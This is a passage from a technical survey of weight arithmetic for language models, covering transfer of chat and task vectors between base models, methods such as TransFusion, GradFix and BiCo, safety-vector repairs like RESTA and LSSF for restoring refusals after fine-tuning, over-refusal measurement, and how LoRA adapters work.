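All of these methods need a donor and a target with matching weights. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, get around this by turning the difference between two models into training text. Their method, CoDIT, writes answers to instructions one token at a time, using both the base and the post-trained version of a teacher model. Among the tokens that the post-trained version finds plausible, it picks the one with the highest score:

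s = log P_post(token) − log P_base(token)

The score favours tokens that post-training made more likely. To first order, it is τ · ∇ log P_base(token), where τ is the teacher's chat vector. A gradient step training the base model on the chosen token would therefore move the weights further along τ than a step on any other token.

Ichinose and colleagues used CoDIT to generate answers to 250,333 instructions, then trained base models on them. With Google's Gemma-3-27B as the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.1 on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, compared with 48.3 after training on the teacher's ordinary answers. CoDIT did better than ordinary answers in all nine pairings of teacher and student on that test. Training takes far more computation than weight arithmetic, but it remains possible when a model's unusual architecture rules out that method.

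## Moving a weight difference to a different base model

In most of the transplants so far, the donor and the target shared a base model. But DocChat derives from Llama 3, and a residual from Llama 3.1 improved its instruction-following more than Llama 3's own did. If vectors often transfer between base models like this, the owner of a specialized model has many possible donors beyond the models that share its base.

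Plain addition requires both models to have the same architecture and matrix dimensions, though a developer can skip a few mismatched layers, as Huang and colleagues did with Breeze. To work well, it also needs the weight at a given position to have a similar function in both models. Merging software gives no warning when the functions differ.

### Permutation symmetry

A network with one input, x, and two hidden units is enough to show the problem. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds the two products. In model A below, unit 1 responds to positive inputs and unit 2 to negative ones. Model B has the same two units in the opposite order.

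| | Unit 1: input, output weight | Unit 2: input, output weight | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 3 | −1, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Model B | −1, 1 | 2, 3 | 6 | 1 |
| A after fine-tuning | 2, 4 | −1, 1 | 8 | 1 |
| B + task vector | −1, 2 | 2, 3 | 6 | 2 |
| B + reordered task vector | −1, 1 | 2, 4 | 8 | 1 |

A and B compute the same function, because the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. Fine-tuning A changed only the output weight of unit 1, so the task vector is +1 at that position and zero everywhere else. In B, that position belongs to the unit for negative inputs. Adding the vector to B therefore doubles the output at x = −1, which fine-tuning A had not changed, and leaves the output at x = 1 unchanged. Moving the +1 to the output weight of B's matching unit gives the intended result.

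In a larger network, reordering a layer's units means reordering the rows of its weight matrix and, to compensate, the columns of the next layer's matrix. If P is the matrix that does the reordering, then

W_ℓ becomes P W_ℓ, and W_(ℓ+1) becomes W_(ℓ+1) Pᵀ

A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and two networks that start from different random values have no reason to settle on the same one. Derivatives of one base keep the base's ordering because fine-tuning moves the weights so little. (A developer can also reorder a model's units on purpose, to block merging.)

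### From one Llama release to the next

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) moved chat vectors between the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, adding each release's vector at full strength to the other release's base model. Their tests include MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge).

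| | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 vector | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 vector | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |

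In both directions, the transplant matched or beat the target's own instruction-tuned version on IFEval. Jindal and colleagues scored IFEval differently, so their figures are not comparable with these. On mathematics, the result depended on the donor. With the older vector, Llama 3.1 scored 29.9 on MATH, close to Llama 3.0 Instruct and 20 points below Llama 3.1 Instruct. With the newer vector, Llama 3.0 scored 44.7, far above Llama 3.0 Instruct. A transplant seems to give the target model roughly the quality of the donor's post-training, though the GPQA results don't fit this pattern.

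*ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) repeated the transfer from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1 with the 70-billion-parameter models. The resulting model reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average performance. It also gained the ability to use tools, which models normally acquire only in post-training.

Vectors from longer post-training also transferred. Tülu 3 was made from Llama 3.1 by supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Lin and colleagues subtracted the Llama 3.1 base weights from the model's weights after each stage and added each difference to the Llama 3.0 base. This raised the GSM8K score from 55.6 to 71.8 with the first stage's vector, 81.1 with the second's and 85.1 with the third's. The Tülu models themselves scored 76.2, 84.1 and 87.9 after the same stages.

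A specialized skill can move in the same way, provided the donor is better at it than the target. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala separately, then added each weight difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the Turkish score rose from 27.7 to 43.2, exactly the donor's score, and Malagasy rose from 27.6 to 32.3. Sinhala fell from 33.0 to 32.3, but its donor had scored only 29.0.

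### Where the transfer failed

Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are neighbouring releases. To find out how far apart two bases can be for a transfer to work, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during pre-training). M1, M2 and M3 come from 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps into the main stage. M4 and M5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a second stage, which used better web text and more science and mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added each checkpoint's vector to the other checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

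| | Target M1 | Target M2 | Target M3 | Target M4 | Target M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + vector from M1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| + vector from M2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| + vector from M3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + vector from M4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| + vector from M5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
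| Target's own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Adding M4's vector to M5 worked slightly better than fine-tuning M5 directly. Adding M1's vector cut M5's accuracy from 65.5% to 19.6%, even though M1 and M5 are checkpoints from the same training run and the fine-tuning data were identical. A common ancestor therefore does not ensure that a vector will transfer if one of the models has trained for a long time since.

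Lin and colleagues infer from this pattern that the bases must be close enough for linear mode connectivity and that the target must already be fairly capable. The experiment can't separate these conditions well, because the two strongest checkpoints, M4 and M5, are also the closest together, at 6,000 steps apart, compared with 300,000 for M1 and M2. Closeness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the distance between M3 and M4 is the same in both directions, yet M3's vector improved M4 by about four points while M4's vector made M3 slightly worse.

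The chat vector transferred instruction-following to an earlier checkpoint better than it transferred mathematics. When the researchers added the chat vector from the finished OLMo 2 to M3, IFEval rose from 15.7 to 68.3, close to the finished instruction-tuned model's 75.6. GSM8K rose only from 24.4 to 40.2, compared with 85.3 for the instruction-tuned model. M3 had not yet gone through the second stage, so it probably lacked mathematical knowledge that the chat vector could not supply. An even earlier checkpoint, which scored near chance on most tests, gained nothing, and its MMLU score fell from 25.0, the level of chance, to 1.4.

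A failed transplant can still be a useful starting point for training. The usual mathematics fine-tuning raised M5 with M1's vector from 19.6% to 78.6%, three points higher than M5 fine-tuned without the vector.

### Re-basin: reordering the vector

If two models differ mainly in the order of their units, matching the units should make the donor's vector usable. Researchers call this matching re-basin because it moves one model into the low-loss region, or basin, of the other. Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth et al., 2023) pairs units with similar weights, one layer at a time. It suits simple networks better than Transformers, whose attention layers are split into parallel heads. Matching all the units of an attention layer at once can mix units from different heads, which changes the function the model computes.

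Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to Transformers in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*. Their method, TransFusion, needs no data or training.

1. **Pair the heads.** Compare heads by the singular values of their weight matrices, which stay the same however the units inside a head are ordered. Choose the pairing with the smallest total difference.
2. **Pair the units.** Within each pair of heads, find the order that makes the two sets of weights most similar. Do the same for the ordinary layers.
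3. **Keep the shortcuts consistent.** A Transformer adds each block's input to its output, so both must end up in the same order.
4. **Reorder and add.** Apply the reordering π to the task vector instead of the donor model, and compute θ_B + απ(τ).

The researchers tested this on two CLIP models with the same architecture, pre-trained on different image collections. They fine-tuned one and moved the task vector to the other with α = 1. The accuracies below are calculated from the published gains and losses.

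| | Target alone | + vector | + reordered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs (EuroSAT) | 49.0 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.4 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.0 | 24.0 | 49.6 |

TransFusion beat plain addition by 0.4 to 25.6 points, mostly because plain addition damaged the target model. With TransFusion, the target gained at most five points from the fine-tuned donors, although the donors scored well above 95% on three of the four tasks. The method also protected the target's other abilities. On a separate test of general image recognition, the unmodified vectors for satellite photographs and house numbers each lowered the target's score by about 16 points, while the reordered vectors never lowered it by more than half a point.

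### GradFix: filtering the vector by gradient sign

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, leave the order of the units alone and delete the parts of the vector that would harm the target. Their method, GradFix, needs a few labelled examples of the task. For each example, it computes the gradient g of the target's loss, and the examples then vote on the better direction for each weight. GradFix keeps an entry of the task vector if its sign agrees with the vote and sets it to zero otherwise:

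θ_new = θ_B + α (m ⊙ τ), where m_i = 1 if τ_i and −g_i have the same sign, and 0 if not

If the vote gives the true signs, every entry that remains lowers the loss to first order, since the predicted change is

g · α(m ⊙ τ) = −α Σ m_i |g_i| |τ_i| ≤ 0

This guarantee holds only for small steps. The vote also provably becomes reliable as examples accumulate. If each example gives the right sign with probability *p*, above one half, then N independent examples give the right majority with probability at least 1 − exp(−2N(*p* − ½)²). For *p* = 0.6 and ten examples, however, this bound guarantees only an 18% chance of a correct majority, which is below the 50% chance from random guessing. The support for using so few examples therefore comes from the experiments.

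Those experiments again used pairs of CLIP models with different pre-training. The table shows average accuracy on five image tasks. Some of these averages were calculated from the scores on each task.

| | Labelled images per class | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0 | 54.4 |
| + vector | 0 | 54.8 |
| TransFusion | 0 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the few images | 1 | 59.9 |
| GradFix | 1 | 64.5 |
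| Fine-tuning on the few images | 5 | 65.0 |
| GradFix | 5 | 67.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the full dataset | all | 94.7 |

Plain addition did no harm here because the researchers chose α on held-out data, and a small enough α makes any vector harmless. GradFix beat plain addition by about ten points with one image per class and by 13 with five. For transfer between two T5 text models, plain addition averaged 42.1% on five tasks, GradFix reached 58.5% with 50 examples per class, and full fine-tuning reached 89.4%.

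It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the donor. One variant took every sign from the target's gradients and only the sizes of the changes from the donor's vector. It scored 64.2% with one image per class, almost the same as GradFix. The donor's signs therefore added very little, and much of GradFix's gain may come from the labelled images. A fairer test would use the same gradient signs but change every weight by the same amount, without a donor.

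### Rotating the vector into the target's coordinates

Reordering units can help only if each one has a counterpart in the other model. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two separately pre-trained CLIP models and found that they grouped images in much the same way, although their features were almost unrelated when compared number by number. The models seemed to hold similar information in different coordinates, like two maps of a town with north in different places. A rotation can align such coordinates even when no reordering can.

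Their method, BiCo, runs the same labelled examples through both base models. For each layer, it finds the rotation R_in that best turns the donor's inputs into the target's, and the rotation R_out that does the same for the gradients at the layer's output. The transplanted change is then

τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in

The gradients matter because gradient descent builds each layer's task vector from products of inputs and output gradients. Rotating only the input side gave 61.2%, slightly worse than leaving the target model unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on eight image tasks. The last three transfer methods used five labelled images per class. The right-hand column, calculated from the averages, shows how much of the gain from full fine-tuning each method achieved.

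| | Average accuracy | Share of fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 62.2 | 0% |
| + vector, full strength | 54.2 | negative |
| TransFusion | 63.7 | 5% |
| THESEUS | 68.9 | 22% |
| GradFix | 70.8 | 28% |
| BiCo | 80.0 | 58% |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.9 | 100% |

*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) introduced THESEUS, an earlier rotation method that aligns each layer's inputs and outputs and needs no gradients. In the paper's own comparison, THESEUS did about as well as GradFix or slightly better and was much less sensitive to the scaling coefficient α. Raising α from 1 to 2 increased THESEUS's score from 71.2% to 73.3% but reduced GradFix's from 54.5% to 36.1%.

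Rotations also relax the hard requirement, because R_in and R_out can be rectangular and so can connect layers of different widths. With 100 examples, BiCo raised a wider CLIP model from 57.7% to 76.5% using a narrower model's vector. Padding the vector with zeros to make it fit lowered accuracy to 53.8%. For a target that was also twice as deep, BiCo matched each layer to the donor's layer at the nearest relative depth, and accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.2%. (The published average for that unmodified target is 70.3%, but its eight scores average 73.0%.)

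The language tests are much more limited. Both teams moved vectors from a larger T5 to a smaller one, then trained a new classifier on top before measuring accuracy. THESEUS also improved a T5 model's summaries. These experiments don't show whether a rotated chat vector would make an unrelated language model follow instructions.

### How close the models must be

Plain addition needs a donor whose base shares most of its training with the target's. A shared base is the safest case, but neighbouring releases can work almost as well. The donor and target can even have different training objectives. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) added the chat vector of Qwen2.5-7B, which writes one token after another, to Dream-7B, a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in any order. Dream's developers had started from Qwen2.5's weights. Adding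 the donor's vector improved scores on all nine benchmarks even when a diffusion model already had its own instruction tuning.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how similar two models' weights are. A company may train its next version from the old weights or from random ones. If it starts from random weights, simply adding older task vectors to the new model probably won't work, even if every matrix keeps its shape. An outsider can test a vector by adding it at several strengths and running a benchmark, which takes far less compute than training.

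When the models are unrelated, simply adding the weight difference has no effect at low strength and damages the target at full strength. The methods that recover a substantial part of the skill need example inputs from the task, and GradFix and BiCo also need labels. Someone with such examples could also fine-tune the target on them directly. In the GradFix experiments, fine-tuning on five images per class came within three points of the transplant.

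## Restoring safe behaviour with a safety vector

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals of dangerous requests, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Adding a safety vector is meant to restore the refusals without repeating safety training.

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with three to eight billion parameters on harmless data. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of up to five kinds of data, then averaged each copy's refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. Fifteen of the 16 copies refused less often than the original models. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while general instruction data lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on code lowered the rate by only 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B but reduced it from 78.1% to 13.6% in Llama-3.2-3B. The subject of the training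 data therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the refusal rate will fall, so developers have to test each model.

DG-Hard's results suggest that moving a specialized model's weights back towards the chat model can recover some refusals. Moving them further back, towards the base model from before any chat training, makes the model less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two instruction-tuned models with their pre-trained base models, and the blends' safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell to about the level of the base models.

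### RESTA

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed a simple repair called RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". The obvious candidate for a safety vector is the chat vector, which had already made Chinese models refuse inappropriate requests. But chat training teaches helpfulness and safety together, so the chat vector contains both. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead compared the chat model with a counterpart that was still helpful but had lost its safe behaviour:

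τ_safe = θ_chat − θ_unsafe

θ_new = θ_ft + λτ_safe

The argument for this treats the fine-tuning change as two parts, the new skill and a step away from safety. If the size of that step is *c*, then θ_ft = θ_chat + τ_task − cτ_safe, and adding the safety vector gives

θ_new = θ_chat + τ_task + (λ − c)τ_safe

When λ equals *c*, only the new skill remains. In practice nobody knows *c*, and the damage may not lie along τ_safe at all. Bhardwaj and colleagues used λ = 0.5 throughout.

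Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming, and mathematics. GPT-4 judged which answers to harmful questions were unsafe. Averaged over three existing test sets, adding a safety vector (RESTA) reduced unsafe answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned ones, the same rate as the original chat model. The 5.1% result also used DARE, which dropped some of the weight changes from fine-tuning before the safety vector was added. Without DARE, the average was 6.2%.

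The repair was less complete on CatQA, a set of 550 questions that the researchers wrote. Unsafe answers fell from 33.6% to 12.2% with adapters, still far above the chat model's 2.2%. The repair was also weaker outside English. On the Chinese version of CatQA, two adapter-tuned models averaged 55.1% unsafe answers before the repair and 37.8% after it, compared with 15.3% for the chat model.

RESTA only slightly reduced the models' performance on their own tasks, lowering scores by an average of 2.4% with adapters and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. The largest loss was in programming, where fine-tuning with an adapter had raised the score from 11.6% to 15.9% and RESTA lowered it to 14.6%, a difference of two problems out of 164. These results all come from a single chat model, and later researchers found that the same addition could do much more harm to other models.

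### Masking the fine-tuning change

*TRACE* (2026) divides later repairs into those that add a safety vector and those that mask or project the fine-tuning update. An early masking method is subspace-oriented model fusion, which Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, introduced because RESTA works only as far as its vector matches the damage. They start from the aligned model and add back a filtered version of the fine-tuning change:

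θ_new = θ_safe + m ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_safe)

A weight returns to its value in the aligned model where the mask *m* is 0 and keeps its fine-tuned value where *m* is 1. Yi and colleagues train the mask on pairs of safe and unsafe answers until the merged model favours the safe ones. The model's own weights stay fixed during this training, but the method is no longer pure arithmetic because it needs safety data and gradient steps.

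They tested it on the same five kinds of task as RESTA but measured safety differently. GPT-3.5 compared each model's answer with one from the model before any safety training and chose the less harmful. Some scores are negative, so they seem to be wins minus losses and aren't comparable with the share of unsafe answers. The table shows the averages for a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with adapters, using the better of two kinds of mask. The last column is for the mathematics model only.

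| | CatQA preference | BeaverTails preference | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 76.2 | 52.8 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 37.2 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| RESTA | 52.1 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Masked fusion | 77.1 | 33.7 | 10.5 |

RESTA recovered less than half of the loss on CatQA and almost nothing on BeaverTails, another set of harmful questions. With TinyLlama, a fully fine-tuned model of 1.1 billion parameters, RESTA and the mask were closer on safety, but RESTA removed most of the new mathematical skill. Fine-tuning had raised the GSM8K score from 1.3% to 15.1%. The score fell to 2.9% with RESTA and was 15.2% with the mask.

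The mask had an advantage over RESTA because it was trained on safety data that RESTA didn't use. It would be fairer to compare the mask with ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same pairs of answers, but Yi and colleagues did not do this.

### Safety Arithmetic

*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) combines a weight edit with a change to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs. The weight edit subtracts a "harm vector", which amounts to adding a safety vector. Hazra and colleagues first trim the harm vector as in TIES, keeping only the largest 10% of entries, because they found that the model's general knowledge declined as they kept more.

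For the second part, they run about 30 harmful questions through the edited model, each once with a safe answer and once with a harmful one. The main direction in which the activations differ gives a vector *v* for each layer. Whenever the model is in use, the software adds αv to the layer's activations *h* and rescales the result to the original length:

h_new = (h + αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αv‖

The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. The last three models are public fine-tunes for mathematics and code.

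| | Llama 2 chat | WizardMath | LlamaMath | EvolCodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 19.8 | 79.6 | 56.7 | 92.2 |
| Whole vector | 21.7 | 50.8 | 36.0 | 59.8 |
| Trimmed vector | 12.9 | 51.4 | 20.0 | 62.1 |
| Activation shift only | 14.6 | 79.6 | 49.8 | 88.1 |
| Trimmed vector and shift | 6.2 | 37.7 | 15.6 | 51.5 |

In the specialized models, most of the safety improvement came from the weight edit. The activation shift had little effect alone but helped when applied after the edit. Trimming clearly helped two of the four models and made almost no difference to the others. The models lost little of their specialized ability, with each mathematics model's GSM8K score falling by about one percentage point. The repaired code model still gave unsafe answers to half of the requests.

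These figures aren't comparable with RESTA's, even though Hazra and colleagues attribute LlamaMath to Bhardwaj and colleagues and both teams used GPT-4 as the judge. Before any repair, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 24.7% unsafe answers from their adapter-tuned mathematics model and 5.7% from the fully fine-tuned one on a sample of AdvBench questions. Hazra and colleagues started from 56.7%. Differences in the sample, the judge's instructions or the prompt format can evidently affect the unsafe rate more than the choice of repair does.

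### LSSF: keeping the low-rank part

A safety vector may also contain changes that have nothing to do with safety. In *LSSF*, for example, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Its refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20.0 and its instruction-following score fell from 81.7 to 35.0. Thinning the weight change with DARE left reasoning at 20.0 and raised instruction-following only to 45.9.

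LSSF (low-rank safety subspace fusion) tries to keep the useful part of the vector. It handles each weight matrix separately.

1. **Record.** Run 128 harmful questions, with refusals as the answers, through the aligned model and collect the layer's outputs.
2. **Decompose.** Standardise the outputs and use the singular value decomposition to find their main directions, u₁, u₂ and so on, with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on.
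3. **Choose how many to keep.** Direction *i* has a share p_i = σ_i² / Σσ² of the total. Keep the first *r* directions, where *r* is the smallest number whose terms −p_i log p_i add up to more than a fraction η of the sum over all directions.
4. **Project.** Put the chosen directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U and compute τ′ = UUᵀτ_safe. This removes any part of the change that would move the layer's output in another direction.
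5. **Add.** Scale τ′ and add it to the fine-tuned model.

If three directions have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their entropy terms are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The first term is 31% of their sum and the first two together are 71%, so a threshold of η = 0.5 keeps two directions. Zhou and colleagues also give the strongest directions extra weight.

Adding only the projected part of the vector to Llama 3.1 kept the refusal rate at 98%. The model scored 68.5 on reasoning and 81.9 on instruction-following, both slightly above the unmodified model. This is good evidence that most of the damage came from parts of the vector that were not needed for refusal.

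They then compared LSSF with RESTA on derivatives of two models. The task score is accuracy for the two classification tasks and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, for the medical task. Refusals are measured on CatQA, and all figures are percentages.

| | Task: fine-tuned | Task: RESTA | Task: LSSF | Refusals: fine-tuned | Refusals: RESTA | Refusals: LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
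| Llama 3.1, news topics | 86 | 69 | 85 | 12 | 72 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, Yahoo questions | 63 | 25 | 64 | 12 | 62 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1, medical answers | 44 | 18 | 42 | 12 | 97 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, news topics | 91 | 92 | 92 | 19 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, Yahoo questions | 68 | 63 | 68 | 12 | 81 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, medical answers | 44 | 34 | 42 | 15 | 95 | 95 |

LSSF was at least as good as RESTA in every comparison, but its lead varied by model. On the Qwen news classifier, RESTA's plain vector did equally well. On the Llama derivatives, the plain vector reduced specialized performance far more than Bhardwaj and colleagues had found with Llama 2.

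That side effect may come partly from adding too much of the vector. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adding a safety vector at full strength lowered the refusal rate further, to 13.5%, and cut the model's score on medical exam questions from 50.6% to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The full-strength vector evidently broke the model rather than making it over-cautious. At λ = 0.2, the refusal rate rose from 57.5% to 72.0% and the medical score was still 50.0%.

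With each method tuned separately, their version of RESTA reached only 60.0% on HarmBench and lost four points of medical accuracy. SafeMerge, which blends only selected layers, matched the 72.0% and scored 53.1% on the medical questions. In a wider comparison across eight combinations of model and training subject, the three best weight edits had almost identical refusal rates. These results give little reason to expect one refinement to work best in every setting.

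*EnchTable* (2025) extracts the safety vector with linearized fine-tuning, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had used to reduce interference. It then scales the vector to limit conflict with the model's specialty.

### Refusal rates and over-refusal

A model that refuses every request would score perfectly on a test of harmful requests. Strong results should therefore be checked with a second test of harmless requests, preferably ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between refusing enough harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones.

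Hazra and colleagues did run such a test, using a set of harmless prompts called XSTest. Safety Arithmetic lowered the refusal rate of Llama 2 from 17.8% to 8.7%, and those of all three specialized models also fell. The rate rose slightly, from 5.2% to 5.7%, only for Mistral, another chat model they repaired. The fall in unsafe answers from these models therefore can't be due to a general tendency to refuse.

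LSSF's refusal rates are harder to interpret because its Llama derivatives refused 99% to 100% of AdvBench requests, while unmodified Llama 3.1 refused 87% in the jailbreak experiment. The derivatives may be safer than the original, or they may refuse too readily. Their good task scores rule out refusal of ordinary news articles and medical questions, but these rarely resemble harmful requests, so the derivatives may still refuse harmless requests that do.

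Seth and colleagues saw a similar rise when they applied a safety vector to a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on mathematics. Its safety score rose from 77.5% to 96.7%, well above the original chat model's 80.3%. Their software reports refusals of harmless prompts separately, so over-refusal can't raise the safety score.

Measured refusal rates also depend on which harmful requests are tested. One of their medical models refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but 22.1% of AdvBench requests. When they fine-tuned another model on 1,035 loan decisions, its general refusal rate fell by only four points, but it stopped refusing requests for unlawful lending discrimination. The share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A weight repair raised general refusals to 93.5%, above their starting level, yet 91.7% of the lending answers still relied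 on such traits. Testing only general refusals would have missed most of the problem both before and after the repair.

### Poor alignment in merged models

Merging is another way to add safe behaviour. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolated between the weight changes from domain training and those from alignment. They report that the resulting specialized models were safer and remained useful.

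But the same arithmetic can weaken safety, as Song and Zheng warn, even unintentionally. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular merging methods and found that merged models inherited their components' poor alignment as well as their expertise. A developer who adds a donor for its programming skill may also import its willingness to answer dangerous questions. To preserve safety as well as expertise, Hammoud and colleagues generate examples of safe answers and of the specialist subjects, then use both to choose the merging coefficients.

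Yi and colleagues merged four models that had each lost some safety while learning a different task. With three of the four merging methods, the merged model scored 1 to 20 points higher for safety on CatQA than the separate models did on average. All four came from the same aligned model, so merging may have diluted the damage to each one. Merging wouldn't help in this way if the models all had the same fault.

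### Where safe behaviour sits in the weights

Since adding a safety vector can restore refusals, harmless fine-tuning probably leaves much of the mechanism behind them intact. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, a 2026 preprint, supports this with a different method, SPECTRA, which takes the direction associated with refusal in a chat model's activations and writes it into the weights of a fine-tuned derivative. The same direction worked across several derivatives, which suggests that they still represent refusal in much the same way.

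A safety vector can work even if safety has no place of its own in the weights, because a task vector can carry a behaviour that depends on small changes to every weight in the model. Zhou and colleagues claim that their low-rank safety subspace is isolated from general abilities, but *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no evidence of a distinct region for safety. It compared the main directions of weight changes from different kinds of training, and those for helpful and harmful training overlapped strongly.

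The two findings are compatible if LSSF's directions are useful for safety but not exclusive to it. The projection removed changes that damaged reasoning, but other abilities may still use the directions it kept. Repeating the experiment with directions taken from harmless questions would help show whether the result depends on taking them from harmful ones.

A change in refusals also does not imply a change in what the model knows. When *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* blended instruction-tuned models with their bases, ToxiGen safety scores fell, but scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed nearly flat. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 60% and 62% on WMDP at every blend, so the instruction-tuned model already had most of the base model's hazardous knowledge.

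## Attaching, removing and swapping low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter takes far less storage than a task vector, which is as large as the model, so a developer can keep many adapters for one base model and swap between them. The animal-sound model and many of the derivatives that RESTA repaired got their specialties from adapters.

### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation because full fine-tuning of a model as large as GPT-3 produced another 350 GB file for every task. Their method leaves a weight matrix W_0 as it is and learns a small correction to it:

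W = W_0 + sBA

If W_0 has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is much smaller than *d* or *k*. The scale *s* is a fixed number, usually written α/r. (This α is a constant that the developer chooses before training, not a blending weight.)

1. Freeze W_0, so that training cannot change it.
2. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, and the model starts as an exact copy of the base.
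3. Run ordinary gradient steps, but adjust only A and B.
4. Save A and B in a file of their own.

Only one of the two matrices starts at zero. The gradient for each matrix is proportional to the other matrix, so if both started at zero, neither would ever change.

To illustrate the restriction with rank 1 and *s* = 1, let B be the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (0.1, 0, −0.2). The product BA has the rows (0.1, 0, −0.2), (0.2, 0, −0.4) and (0, 0, 0). Six trained numbers determine all nine entries, but every row must be a multiple of A. A determines which inputs the update responds to, and B determines how the response changes the layer's output. A rank-16 update is a sum of sixteen such matrices.

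For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 numbers each, so LoRA trains 131,072, or one for every 128 weights in the matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's attention matrices, at rank 4, and got an adapter file of about 35 MB. Training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because training software stores extra values for each number it adjusts, and LoRA adjusts far fewer.

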